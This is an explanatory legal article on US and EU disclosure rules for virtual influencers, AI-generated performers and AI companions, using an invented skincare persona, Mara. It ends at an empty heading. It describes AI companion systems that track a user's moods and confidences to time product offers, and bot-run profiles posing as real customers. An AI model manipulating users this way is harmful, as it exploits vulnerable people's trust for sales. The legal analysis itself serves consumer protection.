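# Disclosure rules for virtual influencers, AI-generated performers and AI companions

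## What synthetic commercial personas are and what can be disclosed about them

A synthetic commercial persona is an artificial character that a company presents as someone with a personality and uses to sell products, subscriptions or attention. Some personas have Instagram accounts and endorse clothes, some appear for half a minute in an advertisement, and some hold a private conversation with one user for months. A business or a single operator writes each character, generates its words and pictures, and collects the income.

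Disclosure rules require these businesses to tell the public some of that. In the United States, the rules come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, and from states including New York and California. In the European Union, they come mainly from the AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Social media platforms also have their own labelling rules.

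Companies used fictional characters to sell products long before virtual influencers existed. Kellogg has Tony the Tiger, and Coca-Cola borrowed Santa Claus. *#IAMAROBOT* (Masteralexis, McKelvey and Statz, 2021) points out that audiences knew such characters were not real people. But they may not realize that a photorealistic woman with a home city, friends and daily posts is fictional.

### Three kinds of persona

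A virtual influencer is a persona that publishes to followers on social media and endorses products. The modern form dates from April 23, 2016, when an Instagram account called Miquela published its first post. According to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created the character with computer-generated imagery and did not explain what it was. Followers had to guess until April 2018, when a staged "hack" storyline revealed that Miquela and a rival character both belonged to Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. Dapper Labs, a blockchain company, bought Brud in 2021. The income comes from brands, and Marketing Brew's *Brands are still figuring out virtual influencers* (2023) lists Samsung and the clothing chain PacSun among Miquela's partners.

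The business side works much as it does for a human influencer. A brand briefs the operator, they agree on a fee and a number of posts, and the operator produces them. Some operators also sell subscriptions or earn commissions on sales through links. Personas became cheaper to produce after 2023. Early ones needed a 3D artist for every image, whereas an operator can now adapt an image model on a set of reference pictures and get the same face in hundreds of posts. *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month* (Llach, 2024) reports that the Barcelona agency The Clueless created its persona Aitana López when its founder, Rubén Cruz, had few clients. Other outlets have put the monthly income anywhere from €4,000 to about $17,000. Rijo traces all these figures back to the agency, and nobody has audited them. By October 2026 an agency was no longer necessary, because the video start-up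 Higgsfield had updated a tool that lets users insert their own character into existing videos (Angelo, 2026, *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers*).

Some popular personas have no visible sponsor. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted that the profile of one such persona, Mia Zelu, invited collaborations, although its makers did not yet seem to have earned anything from its following. Such an account has no paid post to label, but its operator can later sell access to its audience.

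An AI-generated performer does not need followers or a biography. New York and California law use the term "synthetic performer" for a realistic digital human in an advertisement who is not an identifiable real person. The best-known case is a two-page advertisement for the fashion brand Guess in the August 2025 print edition of *Vogue*, which showed a blonde AI-generated model. Guess paid for the pages, and the marketing agency Seraphinne Vallora generated the pictures, according to The Express Tribune's *Vogue ad featuring AI-generated models for Guess campaign prompts mixed reactions* (2025). The model has no income of its own, but Guess makes money if the clothes sell, and the agency earns its income from work for brands. *Vogue Portugal* had already featured an AI-generated model in June 2024, according to Dawn's *An AI model in Vogue?* (2025).

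Digital replicas are copies of actual people, whose consent and pay are the main legal concern. The retailer H&M, for example, said in March 2025 that 30 models had agreed to have "digital twins" made of them. A synthetic performer does not depict a real person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis of a bill on such performers, gives as its leading example Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from 2025 who has a contract with a talent agency, several advertisements and a social media following, and so is close to being a virtual influencer as well. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected that the program behind the character was trained on performers' work without permission or payment. The union also sponsored the California bill, so some of the pressure for disclosure comes from people who compete with personas for work.

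An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed to sustain a personal relationship with its user. People were confiding in computer programs as early as 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's statements back into questions. Half a century later, in 2017, the San Francisco company Luka released the commercial companion app Replika, after its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Users name their Replika, choose its looks and talk to it for free, and Luka makes money from subscriptions that unlock more features. When the company removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, users who regarded their companion as a partner described the change as a loss, and some as a bereavement. Among larger firms, Character.AI opened its service to the public in 2022, and Meta launched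 28 AI characters in September 2023 and a tool for making one's own in July 2024.

### Publishing to many and conversing with one

Lu, the virtual face of the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, has moved from promoting brands into selling products by chat. The Business of Fashion put Lu's following at 25 million and named Adidas among the brands that use the character. The retailer has since connected Lu to WhatsApp, where customers ask for products and buy them inside the chat. *Winning with AI*, by the consultancy Bain, describes more than 20 AI agents that handle search, recommendation and payment behind Lu. Meta's *Creating an AI-enabled conversational commerce experience at scale with WhatsApp* reports the retailer's own figure for the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy), which is three times that of its app and website. This figure does not measure how much Lu contributes,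 because people who open a chat with a shop may be readier to buy than people who browse, and paying inside the chat saves them effort.

The difference between posting and chatting matters a good deal for disclosure. A post is finished before anyone sees it and is the same for everybody, so a label on it reaches the whole audience, and a journalist or regulator can examine it afterwards. In a chat, the system writes each reply for one person in response to what that person has just written, and usually no outsider reads it. The user may have seen the notice on the opening screen months before asking for advice about something important. The user also keeps giving the system information, and the system can reword a recommendation that did not persuade the user and make it again days later.

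People who message a virtual influencer go from being its audience to having a conversation without noticing the change. Llach reported that celebrities sent Aitana López private messages every week to ask for a date. An agency employee may write the replies to such messages, or the operator may let a language model draft them.

### An invented example: Mara

Mara is an invented example of a synthetic commercial persona. A skincare company presents her as a photorealistic woman who resembles no identifiable person. The company pays for 12 videos in which Mara talks about its creams, and people see them in New York, Los Angeles and Munich. It also sells subscriptions to a chat in which the system replies as Mara, stores what each subscriber confides and recommends the company's products. Mara is a synthetic performer in the videos and a companion in the chat. When the videos run on her own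 account, she is also a virtual influencer.

### Four facts a disclosure might reveal

The most obvious thing to disclose about Mara is that she is artificial. An artificiality disclosure is a statement that the persona, or the content showing it, is not human or was made with AI. These are not quite the same, since a human employee can type the messages for a persona with a generated face, and an AI system can write them for a persona shown with a real woman's photograph. A disclosure's wording can also leave room for misunderstanding. In the Guess advertisement, small print at the top of the page read "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI". Aperture's *Fashion Photography's AI Reckoning* took this as a sign that Guess was not trying to fool anyone. But the line describes a production method, and a reader who noticed it could still have supposed that the agency had used AI to retouch a photograph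 of a living model.

A sponsorship disclosure is a statement that someone with a commercial interest pays for or controls the message. Payment and control are seldom separate with human endorsers, but they can be with synthetic personas. Adidas can hire a persona for one post, and the word "ad" on that post then discloses the relationship fairly well. Magazine Luiza owns Lu outright, so the character doesn't exist apart from the shop. The same is true of Mara, and a label on one of her videos would still let viewers think that her other opinions are her own. Followers often see the advertising among posts that seem to show someone's life. *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) describes personas that supposedly attend Paris Fashion Week and get invitations to top restaurants. *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026)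 notes that Miquela's account has backed Black Lives Matter alongside its brand campaigns.

A persona has also never used or felt what it describes. Advertising Law Updates' *Welcome to the Future* recalls lawyers wondering early on how a character without a body could recommend a product or hold an honest opinion of it. Masteralexis and colleagues write that such a character has no feelings or beliefs in any literal sense and can never be a genuine user. In July 2020, an Instagram post showed the virtual influencer Liam Nikuro on the court as a "VIP fan" of the Washington Wizards, when the NBA was admitting no spectators.

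Knowing that a persona is artificial isn't always enough to infer this fact. The inference is easy for a face cream, since anyone who knows that Mara is artificial can work out that she has no skin. It is harder in other campaigns. *Digital hope or digital hype?* (Zarzosa and Ruvalcaba) describes one in which Miquela gave a scripted first-person account of leukemia, from diagnosis to treatment, to recruit young stem-cell donors for a US charity. Miquela was by then openly artificial, but a follower who knew this might still not know whether the script followed a real patient's illness, several patients' or nobody's. It is therefore useful to learn what, if anything, a synthetic testimonial is based on.

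Finally, a conversing persona may use psychological tuning, which means adapting its words, character or timing to an individual user's inferred traits, needs or moods. A full disclosure would state that this adaptation happens, which data it uses and what goal it serves. The goal is easily forgotten, but it may not be apparent from the conversation. A system that remembers a subscriber's bad week to comfort her may begin with the same sentence as one that remembers it to time an offer. Ordinary personalisation need not involve psychological tuning. Bain's account of Lu, for example, mentions data on millions of users and 37 million product listings, but not users' moods.

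People can know any one of these facts and miss the rest. When Miquela's account announced its PacSun sponsorship, the caption joked about never having been to school, "robot things", as The Independent's *PacSun sparks backlash after announcing virtual influencer Lil Miquela* reported. Artificiality and sponsorship were both in the open there, and the post still did not explain on what basis a robot picks clothes. For Mara the gaps look like this:

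| Fact | What the company could tell people | What someone who learns only this may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Artificiality | Mara is AI-generated and no such woman exists | An independent studio runs her and picks products on merit |
| Sponsorship | A skincare company owns Mara and pays for her videos | She is a real woman on the company's payroll |
| Lack of experience | Mara has never tried any of the products | Every subscriber gets the same advice |
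| Adaptation | The system uses your earlier messages to choose what to recommend, and when, so that you buy more | A human adviser reads the messages and has used the creams |

### How the law judges deception

Sellers do not have to disclose every useful fact. General consumer law in the United States and the EU starts from a practice's likely effect on a typical person and does not require proof that anyone was actually deceived.

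Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's policy statement (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. A seller is not liable for every odd misunderstanding. The statement illustrates this with a 1963 decision's example of the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people take a message in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC looks at the overall impression, and fine print may not correct a misleading one. Telling the truth later may not help either. If an unlabelled video brought a subscriber to Mara under the impression that she was a real woman, the company could have broken the law even though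 the chat's first screen disclosed that she was not.

Under the statement, omitting any of the four facts is deceptive only when the missing information is needed to keep a claim, practice or reasonable expectation from being misleading. The FTC says some omissions are lawful even where disclosure would benefit consumers. Whether silence about Mara's adaptation is deceptive would depend on what subscribers reasonably expect of such a chat, and the FTC may ask for evidence of those expectations.

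EU law judges commercial practices by their effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. The EU's Court of Justice defined the standard this way in a 1998 case about egg packaging, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 adopted it, with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. National courts apply it using their own judgment and do not have to commission a survey. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive average consumers and is likely to lead them to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. In 2024 the Court accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

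When a seller targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The EU directive does the same, and it also protects people whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them especially vulnerable in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. If the skincare company aimed Mara's chat at teenagers with acne, a US or German regulator would consider how an ordinary teenager with acne would respond to it. Both tests still use a typical member of a group, but the chat can adapt to a single subscriber whose vulnerability the group may not share.

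## How the FTC's endorsement rules apply to an endorser who does not exist

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (16 CFR Part 255), or Endorsement Guides, explain how the FTC applies Section 5 of the FTC Act to endorsements. Section 5 has no special provision for them. The current version of the Guides took effect on July 26, 2023.

The Guides explain how the FTC interprets Section 5, but they do not have the force of law. To win a case, the FTC has to prove that the advertising was deceptive under Section 5 itself, not just that a company departed from the Guides.

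### Who counts as an endorser

Under the Guides, a promotional message is an endorsement if its audience will probably take it to express the views or experience of someone other than the company behind the advertisement. The endorser is the party whose views the message seems to reflect. Since 2023, the definition has covered a party that "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". The endorser does not have to exist, because the definition depends on what the audience is likely to believe.

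In its *Endorsement Guides Comment* (2020), the consumer group TINA.org listed virtual influencers among four social media trends that the FTC should address. The FTC proposed the "appear to be" wording in July 2022. One commenter then asked for express language on virtual endorsers. Another called the wording ambiguous and said the FTC should name virtual influencers if it meant only them. The FTC replied that the wording also covers the writers of fake reviews and non-existent organisations that purport to endorse products. The Guides themselves never mention virtual influencers, though the FTC's published reply to these comments does.

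The closest example in the Guides involves a dog with a social media account and many followers. A manufacturer sends the dog's owner coupons for a year's worth of dog food and asks the owner to feature the brand. The resulting posts are endorsements. A human runs the account for a character that cannot speak for itself, much as an agency does for Aitana López, although the dog, unlike López, can use the product.

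A person can praise a product in an advertisement without being an endorser. In another of the FTC's examples, an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson praises a pain remedy without claiming to have used it or to be giving a personal opinion. The audience understands this as the company's own message. A famous racing driver who praises tires is an endorser, because many viewers would assume that the driver believes in the tires and knows them well. An actor endorses an exercise machine by calling it the best they have ever tried, but not by only explaining how it works, what it costs and how to order it. The FTC also excludes obviously fictional dramatisations, such as two unnamed shoppers discussing detergent in a supermarket.

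Nolan argues in *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* that a character created by the brand it promotes may count as a spokesperson, and gives Barbie as an example. This fits Lu when it promotes Magazine Luiza, but not when Adidas hires it. It fits Mara less well. The skincare company created her, but someone who sees a photorealistic woman talking about a cream has no reason to know that. Even if everyone knew, Mara would no longer be a spokesperson in the FTC's sense once she said the cream had helped her, because such a spokesperson claims no experience or opinion of their own.

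### Honest opinion and actual use

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience. If the advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been using it when they gave the endorsement. In an FTC example, a radio DJ talks about enjoying coffee from a particular machine in the morning. The advertisement would be deceptive if the DJ had used the machine only at the manufacturer's demonstration. In their guidance, FTC staff tell endorsers not to talk about their experience with a product they haven't tried.

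A persona cannot satisfy these conditions. The people who run Miquela can try on a pair of jeans and like them, but the post appears to give Miquela's opinion, and the Guides do not explain whether the operators' opinion could count instead. Lawyers therefore advise against having a persona express such opinions. Sheppard Mullin's National Law Review article, *FTC Disclosures Still a Focus in Interactive Media* (2026), rules out "I love this coffee!", and Di Giacomo's *Using a Virtual Influencer?* rules out praise for the taste of a drink. The Sheppard Mullin article attributes the prohibition to the FTC, but neither the Guides nor the staff guidance has a specific rule on what a virtual influencer may claim. The lawyers inferred their advice from the general rules on opinion and use.

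A company could have the persona speak a real customer's words instead, but this can also be deceptive. Under the Guides, an advertiser may not pair an endorsement with someone else's image if the image misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser. The FTC's example is an acne website that publishes accurate testimonials next to stock photos of people with near-perfect skin. Mara's generated complexion could mislead viewers in the same way.

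The rules are stricter for expert endorsers, who must have the qualifications that the advertisement implies and must have used them to evaluate the product. An AI-generated doctor has no qualifications and has not evaluated anything. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) says that *The New York Times* reported in July 2026 on hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers who promoted supplements on social media. An "AI-generated" label might tell viewers that the doctor isn't real but still leave them thinking that a real doctor had assessed the supplement.

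### The connection between persona and seller

Advertisers and endorsers must disclose a material connection when it might affect the weight people give the endorsement and a significant minority of the audience does not expect it. Payment, free products, employment and family ties can all qualify. People expect payment in some settings more than in others. The FTC does not require a film star to disclose payment for praising a food's taste in a television commercial, but it expects a doctor to disclose payment for a social media post. Mara's payment might therefore need no disclosure in an ordinary commercial, but it would if the same video appeared on her own account.

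For a virtual persona, a brand's control counts as a material connection just as payment does, according to Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025). This affects the wording of the disclosure. FTC staff let most endorsers say that a company "paid" them, without giving the amount, but consider this inadequate for an employee or co-owner. An influencer who sells their own brand also has to disclose that they own it, unless that is obvious. Under the Guides, it is also deceptive for a trampoline manufacturer to run a review site that looks like an independent institute.

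By the same reasoning, "paid partnership" would be a poor label for one of Mara's videos, because it suggests that she is a separate party who could have turned the work down. "Mara is a character created and owned by this company" would describe the connection accurately and make it clear to viewers that she is not a person.

### What makes a disclosure clear and conspicuous

A clear and conspicuous disclosure is hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It should be visual if the claim that needs it is visual, spoken if the claim is spoken, and both if a video makes the claim both ways. Nothing else in the message should contradict the disclosure, and online it should also be unavoidable.

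Several common practices fail this test. A disclosure on an influencer's profile page is inadequate because people see posts without visiting the profile. A disclosure that appears only after a click on "more" is also inadequate. A platform's built-in label can fail too, and the FTC gives the example of small white text on a light background in a post that lasts five seconds. Putting "digital character" only in a persona's biography may also fail if viewers need that information to avoid being misled by a post.

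The FTC also judges disclosures from the perspective of the group an ad targets. In its example, a company uses online data to find people who have high cholesterol and cannot read English, then advertises to them in their own language but puts the disclosure in English. The FTC considers that disclosure inadequate. It has not extended the example to people whom a seller targets by mood or loneliness. The agency also accepts research suggesting that disclosures do not work for younger children, so a better label would not make a persona's advertising to them safe.

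The Guides and the staff guidance do not discuss a persona that talks with one person in private, and the staff's answers to related questions could support different conclusions. An influencer with a one-year contract must disclose it in every new endorsement, even after eight earlier disclosures, because viewers may have missed them. Staff advise someone who streams a game for hours to repeat the disclosure or keep it on screen. But a trade association's paid ambassador who answers an emailed question about its conference probably need not disclose the relationship, because the person asking most likely knows about it already.

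A subscriber who has just signed up for Mara's chat on the company's website is in much the same position as the person sending that email. The comparison is weaker if Mara recommends a cream after months of conversation about the subscriber's divorce, because the subscriber may still know who owns Mara but not recognise the recommendation as advertising.

### Who is liable

Mara cannot pay a judgment or obey an order, but others can be held liable for her endorsements. Advertisers are liable for misleading or unsubstantiated claims made through endorsements and for failing to disclose unexpected connections with endorsers, and they may be liable even when the endorser is not. Endorsers may be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive, including a false claim to have used the product. Advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may be liable for helping to create or spread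 deceptive endorsements.

Nolan reads these rules as making the creators of a virtual influencer liable alongside the brand. This is not explicit in the Guides, but an agency that writes a persona's posts would normally count as either the endorser or an intermediary. According to the FTC's reply to a comment, a company that only supplies production services and does not develop the content would not. The maker of a video tool could probably rely on that reply, but Mara's owner could not, because it is both her creator and the advertiser.

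The FTC also expects advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. FTC staff recommend approving posts in advance when they will disappear too quickly to monitor. The skincare company can check all 12 of Mara's videos before they are posted. It cannot approve chat replies in advance because the system generates them during the conversation. The company would instead have to restrict the claims the system can make and review samples of the conversations.

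### Does a persona have to say that it is artificial?

Law firms disagree about whether the FTC's Guides require disclosing that an influencer is virtual. Di Giacomo writes that under the Guides, failing to disclose this will count as false and misleading marketing. His firm's *What Are Virtual Influencers and Are They Legal* adds that the FTC has specifically warned about it. Sheppard Mullin's article in the National Law Review finds no explicit rule and considers disclosure necessary only when leaving it out would be likely to mislead consumers. BakerHostetler, in JD Supra's *Hey, how do we contract with a virtual influencer?*, recommends disclosure as good practice when it isn't obvious that the persona is virtual.

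The text of Part 255 supports Sheppard Mullin's reading. It calls for disclosure of material connections, the results buyers can generally expect, the limits of a supposed expert's expertise, and the fact that people shown as customers are not customers. No provision requires an endorser to disclose that it is not human. India's advertising regulator published such a rule in 2021, requiring virtual influencers to tell consumers prominently that they are not interacting with a real human being. The FTC received a request for express language on virtual endorsers but added none.

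Section 255.2(c) comes closest to addressing an endorser who does not exist. An advertisement that presents people as "actual consumers", even by implication, should use actual consumers or clearly disclose that they are not. If one of Mara's videos looks like a customer's recording from her bathroom, the company has to disclose that Mara is not a customer. A human actor in the same scene would need the same disclosure. The duty arises because the video presents Mara as a customer, so it would not apply if she only read out a list of ingredients.

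Di Giacomo's conclusion will still be correct in many cases. If a significant minority of viewers take a photorealistic persona for a real woman, and this affects whether they buy the cream, failing to disclose that she is artificial is deceptive under Section 5. But the FTC has to prove both points. When a commenter asked it to make marketers prove that their audience already understood a connection, the FTC replied that it cannot shift its burden of proving materiality, and that finding out what an audience expects might require empirical testing. A case about undisclosed artificiality would raise the same difficulties, and it would be easier to bring over a skincare testimonial than over a persona who silently carries a handbag.

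### The rule on fake reviews and testimonials

The FTC has a stronger, binding rule that covers some invented endorsers. The Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, 16 CFR Part 465, took effect on October 21, 2024. It prohibits fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, and reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the company, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

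The main difference is in the penalties. In an ordinary Section 5 case about endorsements, the FTC can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and compensation for consumers who lost money. It can also seek civil penalties if the company had already received a formal notice about such practices. Under Part 465, a violation can itself lead to a civil penalty, which the law firm Benesch puts at up to $53,088. If the company broke the rule in all 12 of Mara's videos and a court counted each video as one violation, the maximum would be $637,056.

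If the company posts a five-star review on a retailer's site under Mara's name, it has published a fake review. Whether the rule covers her videos is less certain. It also applies to testimonials, and Di Giacomo noted in October 2026 that it covers some AI-generated ones and may affect virtual influencer campaigns. A video in which Mara poses as an ordinary buyer is close to a written fake review. If viewers recognise her as the company's character, it is harder to argue that they mistake her for a customer.

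### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

No FTC case from 2025 or 2026 appears to be specifically about a virtual influencer or other AI-generated endorser, and the staff's questions and answers on endorsements have no entry on them. But the agency has acted against related practices. On December 22, 2025, it took its first public enforcement step under the fake reviews rule by sending warning letters to 10 unnamed companies. It gave them five days to confirm in writing that they had corrected the problems.

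That month the FTC also withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI company whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. According to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had entered, so anyone who posted the result would be posting a false review. The settlement barred Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for a review of past FTC orders that burden AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The FTC then decided that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and set the order aside. The reversal protects a company that supplies a tool for writing reviews, but not an advertiser that publishes false ones.

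The TruHeight case of 2026 comes closest to synthetic personas. TruHeight sold supplements that it claimed would make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC, it also used bot-run social media profiles that appeared to belong to real users. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the agency will suspend part of it once the company and its principals pay $750,000, because they cannot afford the full amount. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) lists the order's prohibitions, which include misrepresenting whether a reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what they experienced. A company under such an order could hardly present Mara as a customer. But the order binds only TruHeight and its principals, and the case also involved false health claims, so it does not show how the FTC would treat an invented endorser who says nothing else untrue.

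The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own forum for resolving disputes about advertising claims, has taken a clearer position. In August 2026, MediaPost quoted a vice president of NAD, which is part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, as saying that an avatar or virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits". This is an official's statement, and NAD does not appear to have published a decision that applies it to an avatar. Its AI decisions have dealt with what companies claim about AI products. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes one that closed on August 3, 2026, in which NAD examined a claim by the company SafelyYou that its system detects falls with over 99% accuracy.

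### Three lines from Mara

Suppose a company's virtual influencer, Mara, says, "I love this serum." Viewers who take her for a real woman will think she has used the serum and is giving her honest opinion, which is false. Labeling the post as sponsored does not correct that impression, because even a paid endorser must honestly hold the opinions they express. If viewers know that Mara is the company's character, the line is closer to a slogan, and the FTC would have more trouble proving that it misled anyone or affected a purchase. Most legal advice would still be to cut the line.

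"It cleared my skin" is worse because it claims an experience that Mara cannot have had and also claims that the serum works. Labelling her as artificial deals at most with the first claim. The company would still need adequate evidence, probably scientific, that the serum clears skin. It would also need either to show that buyers can generally expect the same result or to disclose what they can generally expect. A "Results not typical" note would not be enough, since earlier FTC research found that people who saw that wording still took the results as representative. If the company has a good clinical trial, Mara could describe its results instead.

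Mara can say that a serum "contains 2% salicylic acid" without having used it, provided the statement is true, because it describes the product. On its own, the statement resembles the actor's description of the exercise machine. But images can also convey an endorsement. The FTC treats a golfer silently hitting a brand's balls as an endorsement, and likewise a paid gamer's visible enjoyment of a game. If Mara gives the percentage while smoothing the serum onto a flawless cheek, viewers may conclude that she uses it and that it works.

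## Laws that require a label on AI-generated people in advertisements

To win a deception case over Mara's videos, the FTC would have to prove that hiding that she was artificial was likely to mislead reasonable viewers and affect what they bought. New York and California have passed laws that require businesses to disclose synthetic performers in their advertisements even if leaving out the disclosure would not mislead viewers or affect what they buy.

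New York enacted the first of these laws on December 11, 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to section 396-b of the state's General Business Law. The amendment took effect on June 9, 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1050 on September 16, 2026. The act has no urgency clause and sets no starting date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the state's general rule for new statutes.

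| | New York § 396-b | California SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A synthetic performer is in the advertisement | A synthetic performer is in it "prominently": demonstrating the product in the foreground, delivering the message, or illustrating or reacting to it |
| Technology | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" | Generative AI |
| Knowledge | The advertiser must actually know | No such condition |
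| Audio-only advertisements | Exempt | Covered |
| Wording | Conspicuous, but no set words | Clear and conspicuous, with words close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted" |
| Advertisements for films, games and other expressive works | Exempt if the performer's use matches its use in the work | Same |
| Translation | Exempt if AI only translates a human performer | Same, and other accessibility features are exempt too |
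| Who is liable | A business that makes an advertisement for what it sells | Anyone who creates an advertisement and causes its publication |
| Duties of the advertising medium | None | Take the advertisement down and stop accepting payment for it after receiving a court order |
| Penalties | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for each later one | Up to $2,500 per violation; also a misdemeanor |
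| Private suits | No express right to sue | People who lost money can seek an injunction and restitution |

### Which performers need a label

New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), defines a synthetic performer by whether its makers intended to give the impression of a human performance, while California's definition depends on whether the result gives a realistic impression of one. Mara meets both definitions.

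Miquela is harder to classify because her creators used computer-generated imagery years before generative AI was good enough to make such images. New York's phrase "a software algorithm" may cover that technique. *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Croke Fairchild, notes that nobody has tested this. California's law would cover only images of Miquela made at least partly with generative AI. A stylised character could need a label in New York but not in California, because New York's definition does not require realism.

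Lawyers are also unsure how much of a person must be visible before an ad needs a disclosure. In Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*, which cites Bloomberg Law, the advertising lawyer Samantha Rothaus says New York's law leaves open whether a partial body or a crowd in the background needs one. Croke Fairchild gives the example of an AI-generated hand modelling a watch. California's "prominently" test excludes people who merely fill the background, but it covers a crowd that cheers for the product, because reacting to the commercial message is enough.

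California's law may not apply to the Guess campaign in *Vogue* that made synthetic models famous, because the campaign consisted of printed still pictures. New York's law covers visual performances in any medium. California's definition of a performer also includes visual performances, but its labeling requirement applies only to advertisements in an "advertising medium". The statute lists publishers among such media but describes the whole group as distributing audio or audiovisual advertisements, so a court would have to decide whether a magazine page counts.

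California requires a label on an AI-generated voice in a podcast advertisement, but New York exempts audio advertisements. Croke Fairchild advises companies not to assume that this exemption covers an AI-generated voice-over in a video. Rothaus considers the exemption a gap because voice-over artists are performers too.

Neither law fits Mara's text chat well, because typed replies are not a visual or spoken performance. If Mara recommended a cream in a generated voice, California's law might apply, because its definition of an advertisement includes digital communications.

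New York's actual-knowledge condition makes no difference to Mara's owner, which created her. It matters more to a brand that buys a finished video from an agency and never asks how it was made. The original bill also counted the knowledge of the company's agents and employees, but the enacted version does not mention them, so it is unclear whether a company "knows" what only its junior designer knows. Careful record-keeping can give a company the knowledge that triggers the duty, but Croke Fairchild still recommends it, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court. The text of California's SB 1050 offers no defence for lack of knowledge. While the bill was pending, ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* called this a less forgiving standard.

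### What the label should contain

New York requires a "conspicuous" disclosure but does not define the word or prescribe a size, position or text. Croke Fairchild suggests phrases such as "AI-generated performer" and recommends following the FTC's clear and conspicuous standard. California defines the standard much as the FTC does and also prescribes the approximate wording. An earlier version of its bill required the label to appear near the performer. Opponents objected that fixed text in a fixed place would not suit every format, and the legislature dropped the placement rule but kept the wording requirement.

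The small print in the Guess advertisement would probably not satisfy either state's law, because it disclosed only that the agency had used AI. For Mara's videos, "No human performer is depicted. Mara is AI-generated" should satisfy both laws if viewers can easily see it. The second sentence helps because many viewers have never seen the legal term "synthetic performer".

Even with such a label, an invented customer's endorsement can violate the FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials, as Croke Fairchild warns.

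### Who pays when the label is missing

In New York, the duty falls on a business that makes an advertisement for its own goods or services. Croke Fairchild reads this as placing the main responsibility on the brand and not on an independent agency, because the agency is not advertising its own services. California's law applies to any person who creates an advertisement "and" causes its publication. The "and" could lead to disputes when one company creates the advertisement and another has it published. Seraphinne Vallora generated the Guess pictures, for example, and Guess bought the pages. The statute does not settle whether a brand that commissions an advertisement counts as its creator, though a court might well treat it as one.

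Magazines, broadcasters and streaming services have no duties under New York's law when they only carry someone else's advertisement. California does not require them to check advertisements for synthetic performers either. It requires them to act only when they are served with a court order against a particular advertisement, and then as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible, so a short campaign could be over by then.

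New York's law does not define a violation, so the penalty for leaving the label off Mara's 12 videos depends on how a court counts violations. If each video is one violation, the company would owe $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 11, or $56,000 in total. This is less than a tenth of the $637,056 maximum for 12 violations of the FTC's fake reviews rule. A court could instead count every placement or every day. If the company ran each video on three platforms, counting placements would give 36 violations and a penalty of $176,000. If the court treated the whole campaign as one violation, the company would owe $1,000.

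SB 1050 does not specify how to count violations either. Twelve violations would cost at most $30,000. The bill's opponents feared that courts would count each appearance of an advertisement on a screen as a violation, in which case 10,000 appearances would raise the theoretical maximum to $25 million. They asked for a $25,000 cap but did not get one. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) explains that courts setting these penalties must consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

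Only public prosecutors can seek those penalties. A subscriber who bought a cream after watching an unlabelled video could sue for her money back, but she would have to show that the violation had cost her money. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection therefore expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases. The businesses that opposed the bill expected many private lawsuits and asked for 30 days to correct a missing label before anyone could sue, but the legislature did not grant that either.

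New York's statute does not name an enforcer, but the state's Attorney General has general authority to act against illegal business conduct. By September 2026 the office was receiving its first complaints from the public, according to Net Influencer. As of August 31, Croke Fairchild knew of no guidance from the office on how to comply.

### The dispute over compelled speech

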